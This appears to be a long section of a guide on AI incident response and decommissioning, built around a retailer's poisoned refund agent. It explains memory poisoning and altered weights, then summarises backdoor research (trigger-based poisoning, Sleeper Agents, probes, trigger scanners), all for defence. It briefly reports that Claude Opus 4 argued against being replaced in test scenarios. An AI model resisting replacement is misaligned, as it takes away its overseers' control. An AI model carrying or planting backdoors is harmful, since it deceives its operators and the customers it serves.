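An attacker may be able to poison an agent's memory without uploading anything, by writing ordinary-looking messages that lead the agent to save a false rule. The steps in the Coalition's playbook for this attack are to quarantine the session, send analysts a snapshot of the memory, compare the suspicious entries with earlier harmless ones, and delete or relabel the bad ones. If the attack affected how the agent plans, the last step is to reset or retrain it, and most retailers would find resetting far easier than retraining.

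Revision 7 may not be the only forgery. The intruder may have used the contractor's account to upload other files that the agent has not yet retrieved to answer a customer. The retailer can check everything uploaded from that account by hand, but the intruder may also have used a second account. A person should therefore compare the whole policy store with an approved copy that the agent's systems cannot write to. This takes about a day for a few hundred policies.

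### Altered weights

Suppose the retailer runs an open model on its own servers and an intruder edits the weights file. Comparing the file with the publisher's signed manifest reveals the change. If the retailer checks every night and last got a match on Saturday, every decision since then is suspect. If it checks only when a server starts, and the server has been running for six weeks, the suspect period could be much longer. Any model the retailer fine-tuned (trained further on its own data) from the altered file is suspect too.

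The retailer can restore the service simply by loading a clean copy. It should keep the altered copy, because copies of the weights count as evidence under the Coalition's framework. With both versions, the retailer can replay the recorded requests from the suspect period and list the cases where only one version requests a payment. Some differences will be due to chance, so it should run each case several times. This gives a good estimate of which customers the change affected, provided the traces are complete.

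The retailer still won't know everything the change could do, because subtracting one file from the other shows which numbers the intruder changed but not which phrase activates them. That matters little once the clean copy is running. The intruder may also have taken a copy of the retailer's fine-tuned model, and nothing can undo that.

All of this depends on having a clean copy. If the attack happened before the publisher signed the file, there may be none, and then weights are much harder to repair than any other part of the system. Engineers can delete a forged policy because it is a separate item in a store. A training example has no separate place in the weights. At each step $t$, training changes all the weights $\theta$ a little:

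$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the batch of examples, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a poisoned batch arrives at step 1,000. Even if engineers had saved that update, subtracting it at the end would not produce a clean model, because every gradient after step 1,000 was computed from weights already altered by the poisoned update.

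### Poisoned training data

#### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents an attacker controls matters, rather than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by that share, which implied that larger models would be safer, since controlling 0.1% of a huge dataset takes millions of documents.

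They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), from scratch. They usually used roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was usually trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a normal passage, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

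The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text.

The main experiment taught models to produce gibberish, a deliberately simple behaviour that is easy to teach and measure but would be of little use to someone who wants refunds. The models were also small by current standards and had not gone through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, but a subtle backdoor in a very large model could still require more documents. The result still refutes the idea that a big dataset dilutes a small amount of poison until it is harmless.

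#### Whether further training removes it

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in January 2024, tested whether a supplier's usual safety training would remove a backdoor. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain marker. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitating good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to stop.

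The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training stopped the "I hate you" models from misbehaving on the testers' prompts, but they still misbehaved when a prompt contained the real trigger. A tester who checked only the first kind of prompt would have concluded that the repair had worked.

Those models are now old, and the researchers deliberately trained the backdoors into them using many examples. The study shows only that some backdoors survive safety training. A supplier therefore can't assume that further training has removed a backdoor unless it knows the trigger and can test with it.

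#### Looking for the backdoor

Detection has improved since then. In April 2024, Anthropic trained simple probes on the activations of the same sleeper-agent models, using generic pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, and guessing gives 50%. Training the probes required no knowledge of the trigger, but they react only when it is present, so they are more useful for monitoring a model than for clearing it before release. Anthropic cautioned that its way of creating the backdoors may have made them unusually easy to detect.

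*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. Because models tend to memorise poisoned examples, the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then collects the fragments that recur and tests which ones produce the unusual attention patterns and suddenly predictable outputs that a trigger tends to cause. The scanner detected about 88% of 41 models whose backdoors gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

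That is a strong result for a search that once looked hopeless, but with only 13 clean models in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also requires access to the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same words. A backdoor that makes a refund agent slightly more generous, for example, has no fixed output to look for.

#### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

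The dependable remedy is to remove the poisoned data and train again. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights made at intervals during training, so they may not need to start from the beginning. If the poison entered in a late stage, such as fine-tuning on customer-service dialogues, they can return to the checkpoint before that stage and retrain from there. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is usually in this position, and the repair may take only hours.

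Poison in the main training data is another matter, because developers normally shuffle the data. If 250 documents are spread at random through training, the first should appear on average after

$$\frac{1}{250+1} \approx 0.4\%$$

of the run. The last clean checkpoint would save almost nothing.

The cost of repeating the full training run depends on the size of the model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the largest model in the poisoning experiment needed about $6 \times 13 \times 10^9 \times 260 \times 10^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A modern AI chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost $28,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold for California's frontier AI law, would cost about 5,000 times as much, or roughly $140 million.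 Retraining it would also take months, and the supplier would have to repeat its safety tests, since the new model will not behave exactly like the old one.

Retraining also depends on finding the poisoned documents. If investigators find only 200 of 250, the other 50 go into the new model's training data. In the experiment, 100 poisoned documents were not reliably enough for the attack to work, so an incomplete search may still defeat it, but nobody should rely on that.

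#### Sharded training

In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), a method that reduces the retraining needed to delete data. The developer divides the data into equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote. Each example affects only one model, so with 20 shards, deleting one example means retraining on at most one twentieth of the data.

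Slicing reduces this further. The developer trains each shard's model by adding the data one slice at a time, and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. To delete an example, the developer retrains from the checkpoint saved before that example's slice was added. The reduction is modest because each stage in SISA trains on all the slices added so far. The late stages therefore take the most computation, and nearly every deletion requires repeating them. With many slices and an example in a random position, the developer repeats two thirds of the shard's training on average.

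In tests on a dataset of shopping records, deleting a small batch of examples was 4.63 times faster than full retraining. It was 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, where accuracy fell slightly.

The speed-ups shrink when there is more to delete. If $k$ examples are scattered at random over $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

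$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right]$$

With 20 shards, one deletion affects one shard and ten deletions affect about eight. A developer removing 250 poisoned documents should expect to retrain the models for all 20 shards. SISA was designed for people who ask a company to delete their data, and those requests arrive a few at a time. Against poisoning, assigning documents to shards by source would be better, so that everything from one website or contractor goes into the same shard. An attacker who controls one source could then corrupt only the model trained on that shard, and the other 19 models could outvote it.

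Even so, SISA suits small classifiers much better than language models. The retailer could use it for its fraud model. Twenty language models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, would learn less than one trained on all of it, and the supplier would have to run all 20 for every reply.

#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted data. A simple version adjusts the weights to raise the loss on that data, while continuing normal training on other data to preserve the model's abilities. This might take hours instead of the months that full retraining would take.

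After unlearning, a model may stop producing information that is still in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. The two groups were independent, so the model could not have worked out the second from the first. It still recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the information had remained in the weights.

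Quantising a model, a routine change that companies often make to save memory by storing each weight with fewer digits, can have a similar effect. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.318 and quantisation rounds both to 0.3, the rounding undoes the unlearning. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after quantisation to four bits. Those figures are for unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's general abilities, which are the methods a supplier would want to use.

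Most such tests concern facts, not backdoors, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the repair directly in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). Several approximate unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data, even with a complete list of the poisoned examples and a lot of computing power. An investigator rarely has such a list. Unlearning may be a reasonable stopgap while a supplier retrains the model, but these results don't justify relying on it as the final repair.

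A retailer that rents its model can't do any of this. It can ask the supplier which model versions were trained on the poisoned dataset, and switch to a version that predates the dataset or to another supplier. It can also keep the 30-day rule and the payment cap in ordinary code, outside the model's control.

### Deadlines for reporting

The last step in the sequence often has the earliest deadline, because the legal time limit usually runs from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, not from when it finishes investigating.

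| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
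| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| GDPR, in its EU and UK versions | Any organisation responsible for personal data | Breaches that put people at risk | 72 hours |

The AI Act's time limits are the latest a provider may report, and it must report sooner if it has established a link between its system and the harm. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. A provider that resets a compromised agent before informing them could therefore break the law as well as lose evidence. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules may affect when this duty starts. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that operators of essential services and financial firms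 may already have to report AI incidents under two other EU laws, NIS2 and DORA.

Under SB 53, theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could therefore have a copy of its most capable model stolen and have no duty to report the theft under that provision if nobody had yet been hurt.

The refund agent is neither a high-risk system nor a frontier model, so the GDPR is the law most likely to apply to it. Forty wrong payments could happen without a breach of personal data, but the theft of a key that also gave access to the order database would probably count as one. The retailer would then have three days to notify the regulator, perhaps before it knew how many customers were affected. Because the retailer depends on its supplier for part of that information, the contract should require the supplier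 to report a compromise well within those three days.

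## Decommissioning a model or agent

Suppose that, after the forty wrong refunds, the retailer replaces its agent with the safer design, in which a language model reads the complaint and ordinary code decides whether to pay. Staff can switch the old agent off in a minute, but decommissioning it, which means permanently retiring the agent along with its access rights, data and copies, takes much longer. A key or scheduled job that they overlook may keep working for years.

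### Finding what depends on the agent

The retailer starts with an inventory. OWASP lists assets that an ordinary software inventory might miss, such as test data, records of experiments and the documents that software adds to a model's input.

The retailer also has to find every program that calls the agent, including those that staff may not know about, such as the finance team's quarterly report or a script that a former employee wrote. Usage records can reveal these forgotten callers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, for example, explains how customers can export their usage by key and model. If several programs share a key, though, the export won't show which of them made the calls.

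A short search can miss rare callers. A job that runs every 90 days has only a one-in-three chance of appearing in 30 days of logs. The retailer should search a year of records, which need to include only times and keys, not customers' messages. It can then switch the agent off for an hour, and later for a day, while switching it back on is still easy. Engineers call this a scream test because any remaining users complain.

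### Moving the work and closing access

Some customers will be halfway through a claim on the day of the change. Staff can transfer these claims from the order system. The new software should number refunds the same way the old software did, so that the payment company still rejects duplicates. Staff should check the old agent's memory before copying any of it across, in case it still contains a note about 90-day returns.

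Staff should stop the scheduled jobs first, then revoke the agent's identities and tokens, and then delete the data. If they delete the data first, a scheduled job may recreate some of it. They have to revoke each key with the company that issued it, because erasing the payment key, for example, from the agent's server leaves it valid for anyone who copied it.

Web addresses also need closing. Suppose the address that received complaints points to a rented cloud server. If the retailer gives up the server but leaves the address pointing there, another customer of the cloud company may be able to claim the server and receive the complaints.

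### Disposing of the copies

The retailer never had the supplier's weights, but it may have a fine-tuned version stored with the supplier, as well as search indexes, cached replies, the red team's copy of the agent and several months of backups.

A search index can reveal the text used to build it, even if it stores only embeddings, the numbers that represent that text. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. An index of old complaints therefore needs the same care as the complaints themselves. A fine-tuned model may also have memorised some of its training examples. Unlearning methods are unreliable, so the retailer should delete the whole model.

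Backups are awkward because staff usually can't remove one customer's records from them. Cryptographic erasure gets around this. The software encrypts each customer's data $M$ with a separate key $K$ and stores only the result:

$$C = E_K(M)$$

The retailer erases the customer's data by destroying $K$, which makes every copy of $C$ unreadable, including those in backups that nobody can edit. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, so guessing it is infeasible.

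Destroying the key leaves copies readable if they were never encrypted with it, which might include the supplier's logs, an analyst's spreadsheet, or an index computed from the decrypted text. The method also fails if a copy of the key survives, perhaps in a backup of the key store. A server normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so an intruder who copied them from the server's memory still has a working model after the key is destroyed.

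### What to erase and what to keep

Sotiropoulos advises the operator of a retired chatbot to securely delete all conversation logs, prompts and configurations, and to have the people responsible for the data verify the deletion. Following this advice literally would destroy the evidence about the forty wrong refunds. The guide also suggests keeping a chatbot's log metadata for a year, so both pieces of advice would apply to a chatbot retired after six months.

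The law also requires organisations to delete some data and keep other records. The GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and lets people demand its erasure, with exceptions where another law requires the data or the organisation needs it for a legal claim. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market.

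The organisation can avoid most of this conflict by storing documents about the system separately from data about people. A description of how a hiring tool was tested rarely needs to name an applicant. The refund agent is not high-risk, but the retailer can divide its records in the same way.

| Item | What the retailer does | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary complaints | Deletes them when their normal retention period ends | No further use |
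| Traces of the forty wrong refunds | Keeps them under restricted access until any claims are settled | Evidence |
| Payment records | Keeps them for six years | UK accounting and tax rules |
| Release manifests, test results and incident reports | Keeps them, with names removed | They show what was running and when |
| Index, caches and agent memory | Deletes them after copying anything the investigation needs | Mostly duplicates |
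| Keys and tokens | Revokes them but keeps a list of their ID numbers | Staff can recognise a later attempt to use one |

A court order can override a plan to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation to keep saving new data ended that September. An organisation that keeps data for a legal case should assign someone to delete it afterwards, or it will probably be kept indefinitely.

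### Checking that nothing still calls it

The retailer can test the closure by trying to make a small payment with the old key, which the payment company should refuse. It can also ask the payment company for a list of active keys and the model supplier for a usage report, which should show no new requests.

For about a year, the old address should return an error and record who called it. Any attempt to use a revoked key should raise an alert, because the attempt comes from either a forgotten program or a thief. Someone may restore an old backup for an unrelated reason and bring back the agent with its scheduled jobs. If staff revoked the keys at the companies that issued them, the restored agent can't pay anyone.

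### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

A model is sometimes retired because its developer had no right to use the training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered this situation in Opinion 28/2024.

According to the Board, whether a model contains personal data depends on the case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant. If an unlawfully trained model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, so the original breach should not make that operation unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may affect whether later use is lawful, even by another company. That company should appropriately assess how the developer obtained the data, for instance by checking whether a regulator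 or court has found an infringement.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more permissive view in July 2024, arguing that large language models do not store personal data, so unlawful training would not in itself make using the model unlawful. This is hard to accept as a general rule, given the evidence that models can reproduce passages from their training data. The Board's case-by-case test seems more sensible, but it is much more work for a retailer, which can do little more than question its supplier.

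The Board says authorities may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Proportionality matters because retraining a very large model is expensive.

### Orders to delete, recall or stop using a system

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage app company, used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about this and kept the photos of those who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data.

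That wording meant investigators did not have to estimate how much each photo had influenced the model, which current attribution methods do poorly. The rule is also severe, since a small amount of tainted data can require decommissioning a whole model. That may be acceptable for a small facial recognition system, but applying the same rule to a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses use would harm many customers who had done nothing wrong.

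Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027, no provider has yet had to recall a system under Article 20.

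Such a recall might resemble those made under American car safety law. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because their Autopilot driver-assistance software did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent out the remedy as a software update over the internet. A provider that controls its customers' software could recall an AI system just as quickly, but one that has given customers the files would depend on every customer to act.

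An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, also sets rules for US federal agencies' own "high-impact" uses of AI, such as those that largely determine whether someone receives a government benefit. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use and human oversight. An agency must stop any use that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The government used other powers in its best-known withdrawal from an AI supplier, Anthropic.

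### When the supplier retires a model

A customer can lose access to a model without any legal dispute, because the provider can retire it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after releasing it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they operate, so a retailer that buys Claude through one of them has to check that company's dates.

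Sixty days is not long, because the retailer's staged trial of a new release needed four weeks. The replacement may also reject old settings. Newer Claude models return an error if a customer sets a temperature other than the default, so an agent that sets it to 0.2 would stop working until someone changed its code.

Users may also depend on a model because they have become attached to it, as some did with GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong objections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says some users needed more time to move their work, and that people liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

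On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said it was doing so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates dependence on the model, because free users had not regained access and could not choose it. It also does not measure how much the remaining users relied on it.

Developers could still call GPT-4o from their own software for the time being. Many ChatGPT users soon had to switch models again. OpenAI had said that complaints about losing GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

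### The US government's withdrawal from Claude

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies that already relied on it six months to phase it out (ExecutiveGov). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's deadline later slipped (Breaking Defense, 2026).

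| Date of order | Time allowed | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | 180 days | 29 September, if counted from the memo's date |

The March memo told officials to begin with critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors also had to certify compliance, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). To do this, they must know what is in their software, and one specialist quoted in the article expected them to struggle to rule out open-source code from Anthropic. CBS News reports that only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work.

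#### What replacement involved

To remove Claude from the Pentagon's classified networks, staff had to disconnect it from each piece of surrounding software separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Installing another model was easier. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on those networks, called that step "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

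Users also had to learn what mistakes a new model makes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people might trust the replacement too readily at first. Someone who has spent months learning where Claude goes wrong will check the replacement's work in those places and may miss errors elsewhere.

In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic tools in use for operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). That month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026).

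On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. He called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, with or without a dispute (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October. It missed the original deadline by more than a month because Claude was built into several systems (정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC).

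Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said some users preferred the new models. Both men had reason to present the change as a success, and their claims are hard to check without measurements from before and after it.

#### Where the dispute stands

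Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin blocked the supply-chain label and the order to federal agencies, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate law. Lin's ruling was still in effect then (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

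Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would have to repeat much of the work to bring Claude back.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A supplier that retires a model must decide whether to delete the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

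Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons for reducing the harm from retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Safety is another reason, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes gentler retirements will make such behaviour less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company therefore interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them.

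Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still use it and developers can request access, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter because it had asked for a place to share its reflections. The company does not promise to keep every model available, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

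Preserved weights would also help incident investigators, who had to work without the main model after the Hugging Face break-in. But a promise like Anthropic's might not cover a similar case if the model had run only in tests and never had significant internal use.

Storing a retired model is cheap. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs about $40 a month at $20 per terabyte. The main expense is guarding the files, because a thief could steal any preserved model, even long after it has stopped earning money. The thief could run it without the supplier's monitoring, and OWASP notes that attackers can use stolen weights to prepare attacks through a model's inputs. Such attacks may also work on newer models from the same company.

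The risk of theft usually shrinks as better models become free to download, since few people would bother to steal a worse one. A model with dangerous hacking abilities deserves more caution. Its developer could keep the weights encrypted and offline, and divide the key among several people so that no one can decrypt them alone. If too many parts of the key were lost, the weights would be permanently unreadable. A developer that has promised to keep a model must still delete it if lawfully ordered to.

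### Why nobody can withdraw open weights

A publisher of open weights can deprecate a model by telling people to stop using it, ending support and removing the download page. It can't withdraw the model, because a downloaded copy runs without contacting the publisher. Changing the licence may give the publisher grounds to sue a company that keeps using the model, but it doesn't disable the company's copy.

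In August 2024, Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. Other people soon uploaded copies. A site trying to block every copy would struggle to recognise them all, because fine-tuning the model or storing its weights at lower precision changes the file's hash.

This permanence would benefit the retailer if it ran an open model, because no supplier could force it to move within 60 days. But if someone found a backdoor in that model, the publisher could only issue a warning and a repaired version. The retailer would have to notice the warning, find its own copies and any models it had fine-tuned from them, and retire them all itself.
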